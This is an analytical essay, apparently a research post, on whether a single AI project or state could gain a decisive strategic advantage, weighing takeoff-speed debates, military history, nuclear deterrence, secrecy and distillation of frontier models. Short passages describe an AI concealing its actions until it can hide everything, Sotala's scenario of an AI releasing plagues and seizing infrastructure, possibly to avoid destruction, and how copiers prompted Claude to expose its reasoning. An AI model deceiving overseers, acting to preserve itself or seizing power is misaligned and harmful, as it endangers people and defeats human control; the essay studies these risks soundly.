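By the late 2010s Christiano had replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes this partly to Hanson's expectation that the first AIs would be uploaded human brains, which looked less likely as machine learning advanced. Christiano disagrees with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, and thinks they distract from a stronger argument that does not depend on them.

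Christiano argues in a 2018 essay that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than to build the thing itself. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly less intelligent one that is almost as useful in the economy and in war. If a company can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much, trained an AI that would merely transform the world, and profited from it in the meantime. A rival could likewise have bought a large military advantage earlier and used it to seize the leader's assets. By the time the strongest system is built, weaker systems will therefore have already made the world richer and better armed.

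Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, he said that if a system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, a system years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have done so first. He expected AI to double the pace of AI research at some point, then perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that. Progress would still be explosive, but people could see it building up.

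Continuity by itself guarantees only that the slightly worse system exists. If the leader built that one too, its rivals gain nothing from it. Christiano says that "someone else" can train the weaker system because he expects a crowded field, with companies investing so heavily in every promising approach that nobody finds a large, easy win. He explains AlphaGo's 2016 leap past earlier Go programs by noting that individual programmers had set the previous standard before DeepMind, a large laboratory, took over. He thought it would be hard, though still possible, to pull ahead in an industry that invests hundreds of billions of dollars.

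Christiano also concedes that a 12-month lead might still be decisive. Even his slow takeoff eventually reaches a stage when world output doubles within a year, rather than the roughly 23 years it takes now. By that measure, a one-year lead at that stage would be as large as a 23-year lead today. His argument therefore shows that a leader would face strong opponents, but leaves open whether they would be strong enough to keep its lead from being decisive.

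Yudkowsky accepts that there are nearly always precursors, but denies that they have a proportionate effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of material that could almost sustain one. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 further neutrons on average, but keeps growing at 1.001. He knew of no earlier company with 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value. An AI's behaviour could also change abruptly while its abilities improved smoothly, because an AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing would wait to act until it could hide everything.

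Yudkowsky's main example of a sudden jump is that humans have brains similar to those of chimpanzees but have had a far greater effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for general usefulness, so a small change could by chance increase it greatly. He argues that AI developers aim for usefulness directly and should therefore pick up gains as they become available. Yudkowsky answers that the human case still proves that a small design change can open up a huge range of abilities. He is right that such jumps are possible, but a single case from evolution is little evidence of how likely developers are to run into one after years of looking for such improvements.

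Yudkowsky's other objection was to Christiano's assumption that the field will be crowded. He argued that important technologies often come from places where few people are investing. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with what the world spent on other vehicles, and no other medium-sized team with AlphaGo's hardware was trying to build a similar system. He allowed that powerful AI might instead come out of a gold rush with dozens of competitors, but he thought this was less typical of the history of technology.

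So far, the leading AI companies have built the same kind of model and kept overtaking one another, which supports Christiano on this point. But the decisive step could still come from a neglected line of research, and people following the public rankings wouldn't see it coming.

Heavy investment by competitors does not always erode a lead, either. Yudkowsky pointed to the chip manufacturer TSMC, which was ahead even though its competitors were spending billions. Christiano predicted in the same conversation that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for AI, couldn't keep its lead and its tenfold markup as the market grew. Instead, Nvidia kept its dominance, and by 2025 it was the most valuable company in the world. It isn't the kind of AI project at issue here, but it stayed ahead for years in a fast-growing market that attracted rich competitors.

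Christiano had named an exception of his own in 2014, in Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book. If one resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent. He thought this would not matter much if the change was slow, and that an abrupt, unexpected change was unlikely. In the same discussion he argued that an economically dominant firm would probably have many of its assets seized by force before it could start taking other people's. This is the counterweight in Kokotajlo's paraphrase, and it may well stop a company. But if the company's own government seizes the assets, that government takes the lead, and power is no more spread than before.

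### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

A newer version of the gradualist view holds that the limits on the speed of change lie entirely outside AI development. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet are "normal" in this sense.

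Their view has consequences for the balance of power among AI projects, though they do not discuss it. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its effects on the world, and notes that regulation and other obstacles could make the effects slow even if the capabilities arrive fast. In that case, Bostrom's comparison applies to the slower takeoff, that of effects. If a company needs five years to turn a better model into factories, weapons or market share, a six-month lead in models gives it little advantage, because its rivals will have equally good models long before it has finished.

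Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient rather than rely on keeping AI from people who would misuse it. Wide availability would spread the use of AI and many of its benefits, but not necessarily control over it.

Yudkowsky relies on the same bottlenecks to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued in 2021 that designing a vaccine already took only a day and bureaucracy took the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. In his view, bureaucracy would hold back every intermediate system in this way, so weaker AI would never enrich and arm the world as Christiano expects. The first system to have a great effect would be one capable enough to bypass the bureaucracy, and it would arrive in a world that had barely changed.

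The two sides therefore agree about how slowly institutions adopt AI, but disagree about whether the strongest systems will need those institutions at all. Kapoor and colleagues reject the idea that superintelligence would simply remove the bottlenecks. They argue that forecasts of explosive progress need testing, and as part of that case they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence only about the systems of 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to check.

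Bottlenecks also differ greatly between uses. A new drug needs trials, doctors and regulators. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own AI research needs no customers and usually no one's permission. A state that uses a model to break into foreign computer networks doesn't have to wait for its targets to reorganise. A lead of a few months could therefore turn into power much faster in AI research or hacking than in medicine.

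## How large a lead would be decisive?

A rival a few months behind may be able to resist the leader or may be outclassed, depending on how much the technology changed in those months. Kokotajlo used military history to estimate how large a lead would be decisive. He argued that, several times since industrialisation, the strongest state could have taken over the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. He concluded that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world, and that none did because none ever got that far ahead.

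### Thirty years of military progress

Kokotajlo expressed the claim in Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. The standard formula depends only on the difference between two ratings, d, and gives the stronger side's chance of winning as 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A lead of 300 points therefore means a chance of about 85 per cent, and a lead of 400 about 91 per cent.

He guessed that in 1941 the Axis powers stood about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them roughly a 15 per cent chance of winning. He put Germany in 1939 about 400 points above Poland, and also about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. For the second comparison, he asked readers to picture the whole country sent back 29 years with its tanks and aircraft.

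Nobody can check such ratings, because armies from different decades never fight each other. His evidence comes from particular weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, by which he meant that one new ship could defeat the entire fleet of the old type. Newer ships made those steamships obsolete a decade or so later, and the battleship *Dreadnought* eventually did the same to its predecessors. He thought fighter aircraft 30 years newer than their opponents would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry. He also argued that any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not opposed it.

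The naval cases support the claim about 30 years, but they also show that a shorter lead may matter little. Britain commissioned *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable battleship three years later. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay said that better designs gave no great advantage in the battleship era, because every country with the shipyards switched to the new type and the race began again. A new design can be decisive only if its owner builds it in quantity before others copy it.

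### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo then applied Christiano's slogan of an Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Thirty years of progress would take 3 years at ten times the speed and 0.3 years (about 16 weeks) at a hundred times, so a lead of that length should be decisive. He put the chance that some project would reach such a position during a soft takeoff at 30 per cent or more.

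In his illustrative scenario, the leader is six months ahead midway through the takeoff. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, that lead is equivalent to 5 to 50 years in that period, not the 15 to 150 he gives. It reaches 30 years only if progress is at least 60 times faster. A gap of four to seven months, like the one between Chinese developers and the American leaders today, would need a speed-up of roughly 50 to 90 times to reach 30 years, assuming that the gap stayed the same length. The few weeks that separate the three leading American companies would be equivalent to less than 30 years even at 100 times the pace.

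There is little evidence that the lead needed for a decisive advantage shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reasoned that a 30-year lead was probably not decisive for most of human history but has been since industrialisation, so the required lead must shrink as progress speeds up. That is consistent with a proportional relation, but also with many others. A commenter suggested measuring a lead by the number of ideas the leader has that its rivals lack. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be better and called his own model "a bit janky". On the commenter's version, a decisive lead is a fixed amount of innovation, and its length in years depends on how quickly the world produces that amount. Kokotajlo hoped someone would find data showing that the years needed had fallen in step with the rise in new ideas, but he had none.

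The conversion also requires everything that makes a state strong to speed up by the same factor. Germany in 1939 had spent years building its aircraft and training their crews. If AI speeds up research a hundredfold but factories only threefold, a project 16 weeks ahead will have designs for weapons that it has no time to build. The conversion is more plausible for hacking tools and other software, which need no factory.

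### Fuel, Afghanistan and doubt

One commenter did not believe the Germany of 1939 could have beaten even the western Europe of 1910. Germany had started the war without enough fuel and munitions to finish it, and until 1941 it imported materials from the Soviet Union that tsarist Russia could not have supplied. The industry of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality. The commenter expected that Europe would fall as fast as the tanks arrived, but that the tanks would then run out of petrol. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could conquer western Europe before its own economy collapsed, or reorganise that economy in a year or two, but he later conceded that he might be wrong.

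An AI project that pulls ahead will still depend on suppliers for chips, electricity and machinery, and some of those suppliers will be in countries that have reason to fear it. A 30-year lead in one company's software is therefore worth less than a 30-year lead across a whole industrial economy.

The same commenter offered the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 as a real example of roughly the gap Kokotajlo had in mind. Most of the serious weapons in the country were left over from the Soviet war that ended in 1989. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power within about two months, but the Taliban returned in 2021. The technological gap was big enough to win battles and replace a government, but not to keep control of the country. This suggests that a lead big enough to win a war may still not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires domination. The case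 is less reassuring if a leader only wants to shut down rival AI projects, which takes far less than governing a population.

The commenter also predicted that several AI systems would each have a decisive advantage at different times during a slow takeoff, and that none would use it because none could be sure of success. Two might have such an advantage at the same time, just as the United States and the Soviet Union both had arsenals large enough to threaten human extinction. Kokotajlo liked this point.

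The nuclear comparison is imperfect, since the ability to destroy a rival differs from the ability to dominate it. But two projects could both hold a decisive advantage if whichever struck first would win. They would look evenly matched by any count of their resources, and each would have a strong reason to strike first.

### The objection from size

Kokotajlo's historical examples were large states, but much of his argument was about companies. Another commenter objected that the 30-year figure applies only to something that already makes up a large part of the world. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about 1/100,000 of world income, so it would have to double about 17 times relative to everyone else combined to match them (2^17 is about 131,000).

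A country with a quarter of the world's output would have to double its output 1.6 times to match the rest of the world. At 3 per cent growth a year, output doubles about 1.3 times in 30 years. A 30-year lead is therefore nearly enough for such a country on size alone, but it would leave a company far short.

AI companies have grown enormously since that exchange. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which is recent sales projected over a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026), to about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company also had $70.7 billion in commitments due within a year, nearly all for computing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI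 Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue near $50 billion. World output in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to World Bank data cited in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

| Project and measure | Annual amount | Share of world output | Doublings needed to match the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's example, 2019 | $1 billion | 1/100,000 | 16.6 |
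| Anthropic, annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1/13,100 | 13.7 |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | 1/2,360 | 11.2 |
| Anthropic, commitments due in the year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | 1/1,670 | 10.7 |
| Anthropic, annualised revenue, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 1/1,460 | 10.5 |

About six of the 17 doublings have therefore already happened, and Anthropic doubled three times in ten months. Its revenue grew by 14 per cent in October, a rate that doubles it about every five months. Ten more doublings at that rate would take between four and five years, but the trend cannot continue that far because the company would have to absorb most of the economy it sells to.

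Revenue also overstates a company's size, because much of it goes to suppliers. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. Subtracting that cost from revenue adds a little more than one doubling to the total. The objection is weaker than it was in 2019, but ten doublings is still a large gap, a factor of about 1,000.

A project's output is only a rough guide to what it could conquer, though. Germany in 1939 produced about a seventh as much as the whole world had in 1910, so if Kokotajlo was right about that imaginary war, better technology can make up for a large difference in output. But a company has no army, so it might be able to conquer less than its output suggests.

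The same commenter added that a decisive advantage is not very interesting when its holder is already nearly as large as the world, since everyone on Earth except one person could easily dominate that one person. Someone else replied that it would matter a great deal if AI allowed the United States to take over the world. Christiano doubted that the argument applied to companies, but Kokotajlo reported in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he agreed a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up.

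### Cortés and Pizarro

Kokotajlo answered the size objection by denying that income predicts who can take over. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico, he had, by Kokotajlo's guess, less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population, yet Cortés ruled the region about three years later. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives a fuller version of this argument.

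Cortés arrived in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 people. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time, then lost the city to an uprising in 1520 and besieged it the next year. Francisco Pizarro brought 168 soldiers to Peru in 1532, captured the Inca emperor in an ambush and gave orders to the empire through him. Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and sometimes his enemies had more cannon.

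The Europeans' weapons were better, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy because, unlike their opponents, they had experience of overseas conquest. In a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* (2020), he described conquest as mostly persuading people to obey. A conqueror can start small, and each victory brings allies for the next battle.

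The historical dispute is mainly about those allies. Kokotajlo says that 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Aztec empire could not have fallen without groups such as the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted it for decades and supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors. The historian Matthew Restall goes further in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, reporting that native people saw the war as a civil war among themselves in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. A review in Times Higher Education, *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004), complained that earlier historians had already taken apart most of the myths Restall attacks, which suggests his view was hardly a fringe one.

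By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés began the final siege with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs, so the two sides were roughly the same size. He had reached that size by gaining the use of other people's resources, not by multiplying his own thousands of times over. A moderate advantage in weapons and tactics then helped him win.

This supports Kokotajlo's answer to the size objection, because a small group that can win the support of larger ones does not need 17 doublings, or even ten. But it makes the conquistadors poor evidence about how long a technological lead has to be. The closest modern equivalent is a company gaining control of its own government, which Kokotajlo later said he had in mind, rather than defeating it in a war.

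Disease is the other point of dispute. Smallpox reached Mexico during the war, and an epidemic in Peru had helped to start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. After readers raised this, Kokotajlo qualified his claim, saying that small forces can conquer large regions at least in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew the qualification after reading three histories of the conquests. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors?* (2020) he explained that Cortés had ruled through the emperor for months before smallpox arrived, and that it killed his allies too. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 per cent.

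A chance of little more than 10 per cent would still make disease a major cause of the actual outcome. According to a report by ICT, Restall also counts disease among the things that doomed the Aztecs, along with political rivalries and Spanish steel. Afonso succeeded without an epidemic, but he took ports rather than empires. The caveat was therefore probably right, but it may not limit the lesson for AI much, because a takeoff would also be a time of disruption.

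One of Kokotajlo's commenters there denied that these were conquests in the modern sense. The Spaniards overthrew two new and hated empires with local help, and most people in the region came under their control only much later. They had far less success against the Maya, who were already divided into many small states. Division among the native peoples therefore helped the Spaniards in central Mexico, where the Aztecs' enemies gave Cortés his army, but hindered them against the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture.

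The AI companies' rivals are also much better informed than the Incas, who according to Kokotajlo knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Governments and competitors know who the leading companies are, use their products and employ people with the same training, so they are much less likely to be caught unprepared.

### An advantage in one capability

Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, had already argued that an AI could dominate the world without first becoming vastly more intelligent than people. It would need only one offensive capability that overpowers the corresponding defences, and enough practical skill to survive what follows. In his example, an AI that is very good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics releases plagues that devastate human society. It then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own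 infrastructure and take over abandoned facilities.

Sotala drew on the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers usually benefit from a new technology first and that defenders have to stop every attack. If so, a small edge in the right field could be decisive. The size of the edge needed depends on the attacker's aims. An AI that cares about living people has to find a less destructive method, which takes more skill. An AI that still relies on power stations run by humans can't kill the people who run them without endangering itself, though it might take that risk if it expects to be destroyed anyway.

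A human-run project resembles Sotala's more constrained AI, because a plague could spread to its own staff and country. His scenario is therefore more a warning about an AI that escapes control than a way for one company to dominate the others. He also assumes a single AI acting against humanity. In a distributed takeoff, other projects would have AI of nearly the same ability and could use it for defence. This helps only if they can produce a vaccine or a software patch as fast as an attacker can produce the threat.

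### Nuclear weapons

Kokotajlo's most specific evidence for the 30-year claim, the battleships and the imagined war of 1910, concerns a world without nuclear weapons. The United States of 2019 would have outclassed any army of 1989, but it still had no way to stop all of the thousands of nuclear warheads that the Soviet Union had on missiles and submarines in 1989. Against a nuclear power, a decisive lead has to include a way to prevent retaliation.

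In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considered whether AI could give a country a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. They distinguished three methods: destroying every enemy weapon at once, disabling the networks through which leaders order a launch, and building missile defences that could stop whatever is fired.

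Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is full of background noise, and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Missile launchers that travel by road are more exposed, because AI could search huge numbers of satellite images for them. But a defender can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think that a cyberattack on command networks may be the most plausible form of attack.

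Nobody can rehearse these attacks against the real target, so a leader would have to stake its survival on a prediction. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of an enemy's 600 warheads would leave 30. Winter-Levy also points out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it.

Nuclear deterrence limits what a state leading in AI can demand, but it doesn't keep power evenly spread. According to Winter-Levy, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on anything the Russian government considers vital. A large lead in AI could still give a state great power on lesser matters, and over countries with no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed protector. One state might dominate most of the world's economy while a few nuclear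 rivals remained independent.

Winter-Levy considers a fast takeoff more dangerous because AI might improve a state's weapons faster than its rivals can protect theirs, which could leave the rivals' arsenals vulnerable for a time. Rivals would notice an ocean-wide sensor network or a huge new missile shield in time to react, but they might not notice that a state had become much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. A decisive lead over a nuclear power would therefore have to last longer than that power takes to discover the threat and protect its weapons, so a hidden lead of a few months could be more dangerous than a visible one of several years.

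## Can the leading project keep its innovations to itself?

Hanson thought a small project could gain a decisive lead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which he considered very unlikely. In 2019 Kokotajlo answered that a project could use everyone else's discoveries while keeping its own secret. This was a large part of his case that there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage during a soft takeoff.

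### Leading without out-innovating the world

Kokotajlo made the argument with a simple model in which many projects do research, each at its own rate. When a project discovers something, it either publishes the discovery or hoards it, using it in-house and letting nobody else copy it. Every project can use all the public innovations plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private innovations has the most overall.

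Suppose ten projects work for a year. The leader makes 12 discoveries and hoards them all. Each of the other nine makes 10, publishes 5 and hoards 5, and no two projects discover the same thing.

| Situation after one year | Innovations the leader can use | Innovations each rival can use |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 57 | 50 |
| The leader makes only 8 discoveries | 53 | 50 |
| The rivals share their private discoveries with one another | 57 | 90 |
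| The rivals also keep all their discoveries from the leader | 12 | 90 |

In the first row the leader is ahead of every rival, although it made fewer than one in eight of the year's discoveries. In the second it is still ahead, although it discovered less than anyone else, because it gave nothing away. The gap also widens, from 7 innovations after one year to 21 after three. Kokotajlo expected it to widen faster than that, since a project with more innovations should also innovate faster. (His later correction concerns whether a growing lead in ideas is also a growing lead in time.)

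The argument succeeds against the claim that a leader must out-innovate the rest of the world. But the leader in this example is only ahead of each rival individually, and the last two rows show how much its lead depends on them working separately. The example also assumes that hoarding has no downside and that no secrets leak.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that secrets escape through leaks, through spying, and when a project sells or uses an innovation in a way that makes it easy to copy. But he argued that none of these would speed up as much as research. People would still work in companies and governments much like today's, on much the same internet, so leaks and successful spying would become only a little more common. Projects also would not need money 10 to 100 times sooner. If a secret takes as long to escape as it does now, but research runs ten times faster, a project can build up ten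 times as many secrets before the first one gets out.

From this he forecast that the leading AI companies would "go quiet" early in the transition. Several would receive huge investments, or governments would nationalise them and fund them almost without limit. They would keep using public research but stop contributing to it. The leader would start about a year ahead of the second project, and leaks, spying and sales would perhaps cut that lead to six months by the middle of the takeoff.

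Britain tried something similar during the Industrial Revolution, when it banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but the bans failed. Samuel Slater, who had learned the design of the new cotton-spinning machines as an apprentice, sailed to the United States in 1789 and rebuilt them there from memory. Kokotajlo argued that Britain failed because it had to guard a whole economy for decades, while an AI project has to guard one organisation for a few years.

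### Why nations stay level and projects might not

Six years earlier, Yudkowsky (2013) had asked a related question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows most should keep pulling further ahead, so why do the leading economies stay fairly close together? He answered that knowledge soon crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year, compared with 3 per cent for Australia's, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Human ancestors, by contrast, moved steadily further ahead of chimpanzees because useful genes that arose in one species could not pass to the other.

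He then asked whether AI projects would be more like countries or species. In an extremely local takeoff, as he pictured it, a few projects lead the field, publish little of their research, and build AI systems so different that an improvement to one is useless to the others. At the opposite extreme, many projects build similar systems and trade improvements freely. A project there earns far more by selling an innovation than by keeping it, just as Stephen King earns more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by being its only reader.

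Whether a project would sell a discovery depends on how quickly it could benefit from using the discovery itself. Yudkowsky imagined a trick that would give its finder superintelligence within five seconds. Nobody would sell it, even for a billion dollars paid in one second, because keeping it secret for five seconds would be worth more. He did not find that case plausible, but a weaker version of the same reasoning applies to any discovery that speeds up a project's own research.

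Yudkowsky leaned towards the local picture, mainly because he expected AI to gain so much from improving itself. He also admitted that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared improvements. He expected both secrecy and incompatible designs to keep innovations from spreading between projects. In 2026 the leading developers are few and publish little about how they build their best models, as in his local picture, but they all build transformers. Secrecy is therefore the main barrier to the spread of their innovations.

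### The price of not selling

Christiano, like Hanson, objected that a project which refuses to sell gives up the revenue it needs to grow. It would soon fall behind its ordinary competitors in technology and computing power. He thought this would hold until the project was already a large part of the world economy. He also thought that if its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted this, because governments would tax or nationalise such a company, or rivals would copy it, long before it got that far.

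Kokotajlo replied that the main objection was true only in the long run. DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept funding it. Investors might spend several years funding a project that seemed close to human-level AI, and armies routinely hoard technology.

Another commenter pointed out that the long run would arrive sooner in a fast-growing economy. If AI made the economy grow 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, the world would probably spend at least a tenth of its income on AI research, and not even Google could keep up without earning money from its work. Kokotajlo came to agree. The investors who can afford the leading project one year will be much poorer than those who can afford it the next, so the lead of a project that relies on their money will shrink. He thought a government-run project could avoid this, because the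 government could tax the booming economy and spend the revenue on secret research.

Evidence since then supports Christiano on the need for money. Anthropic's $70.7 billion in commitments for a single year is about 70 times DeepMind's annual loss in 2019. Investors seem unlikely to pay that much every year for a company with no customers. A government could afford it, since the United States spends more than ten times as much on its armed forces.

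But a project can sell the use of an innovation without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. The commenter who raised the problem suggested this solution, and Kokotajlo accepted it at once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now make most of their AI model revenue this way. A customer sends a question to the company's computers and receives an answer, but never gets the model or the methods behind it. On this point, the evidence supports Kokotajlo's conclusion that a leader can hoard its innovations for years, but not his original idea of how it would fund itself.

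### Have the leading companies gone quiet?

Leading developers have become much quieter about their methods. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's size, design and mix of training text. OpenAI withheld all of these from its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition as one reason. The developers that still publish most freely are largely followers, including DeepSeek and other Chinese companies that release their models' weights with technical reports. A leader that hoards its innovations benefits, as in the first row of the table, because it can learn from DeepSeek's papers without revealing its own methods.

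Secrecy has not always delayed rivals for long, however. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did not explain the training method, and it hid the raw reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on mathematics and programming tests, and published an account of how R1 was trained. Kokotajlo's 2019 model did not include rivals who work out a secret for themselves. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* added them. Rediscovery is especially likely when several projects build the same kind of system, because each can guess where the others are looking, and a released product proves that a method exists.

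Companies also hold back whole models. In April 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He predicted in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the leaders of a project with AI as good as the best humans at every mental task would try to keep it secret for longer while using it to automate their own research. They would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.

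By November 2026 some of this had happened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale and that employees disagreed over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician had used one such model to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

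The employees' motive, unlike the one in Kokotajlo's forecast, is safety. They worry that nobody can reliably control these models. But the effect on rivals is much the same. A company that keeps its best model in-house can use it for research, and nobody outside can study it, build on it or copy it.

Some of the people Mills interviewed favoured a compromise in which companies keep their best models internal and give outsiders only products based on them, for business, science or mathematics. This weakens Christiano's objection further, since a company could earn money from a model that it never releases. But competition limits this strategy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have overtaken one another within weeks, so a company that sells only its second-best model may lose its customers to a rival that sells its best. A company loses little by holding back if it is far ahead, or if its rivals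 hold back too.

The companies still publicise what their models can do. They announce mathematical proofs and publish test results, and OpenAI has begun to disclose some of its progress in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) reproduces a 22 November post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was providing "a lot of transparency into our pretraining progress" and hoped the field could agree on common limits. No government has nationalised a leading American company. Kokotajlo's forecast was therefore right about secret methods and huge investments, and partly right about hidden models, but these companies are far more public than he expected.

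If Anthropic and OpenAI each hold back a model for six months, neither gains a lead over the other. But a delay of three to nine months is longer than the gaps between the three leaders' released models, so a company that held its models back much longer than the other two could gain a lead of months without any change in the public rankings.

### Copying a model through its answers

A company that sells access to its model lets rivals learn from it, even if the model stays on the company's computers. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A developer can also use distillation to copy abilities from a competitor's model that the competitor spent a great deal to develop.

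Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies and attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Alibaba's operators had added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning is more valuable than the answer because a weaker model trained on it can learn how to solve the problem.

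These figures come from an injured company, but the American government reached a similar view. In their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and judged that it had significantly shortened their model development time. They also reported that DeepSeek had distilled American models to train R1, so copying, as well as rediscovery, may have helped DeepSeek respond quickly to o1.

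All this suggests that a leading project would struggle to keep its innovations to itself. Followers can copy a leader's progress by using the service that funds it, which is faster than waiting for a spy or a defector. This may be one reason Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite having less computing power.

Distillation has limits, however. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found the practice spreading from research into ordinary industry. The article also noted that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing. A student model can pick up its teacher's abilities, but distillation doesn't reveal how the teacher's developers trained it or what they will try next. Outsiders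 also cannot distill a model that its owner keeps in-house.

Leaders can also defend a model they sell. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that distillers were collecting around 90 to 99 per cent less data. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company had made Claude's reasoning harder to extract and banned tens of thousands of accounts. If these defences last, they favour Kokotajlo's view, because a leader could sell its best model to almost everyone and still give its rivals little to copy.

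Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reported that Anthropic does not know how long its protections against copying will withstand new techniques. Anthropic had also given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), and it now charges for some blocked requests, including a few from honest customers. Christiano's point therefore holds in a milder form, since secrecy still costs a seller some revenue, but apparently not enough to make it fall behind.

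### Spies, thieves and departing staff

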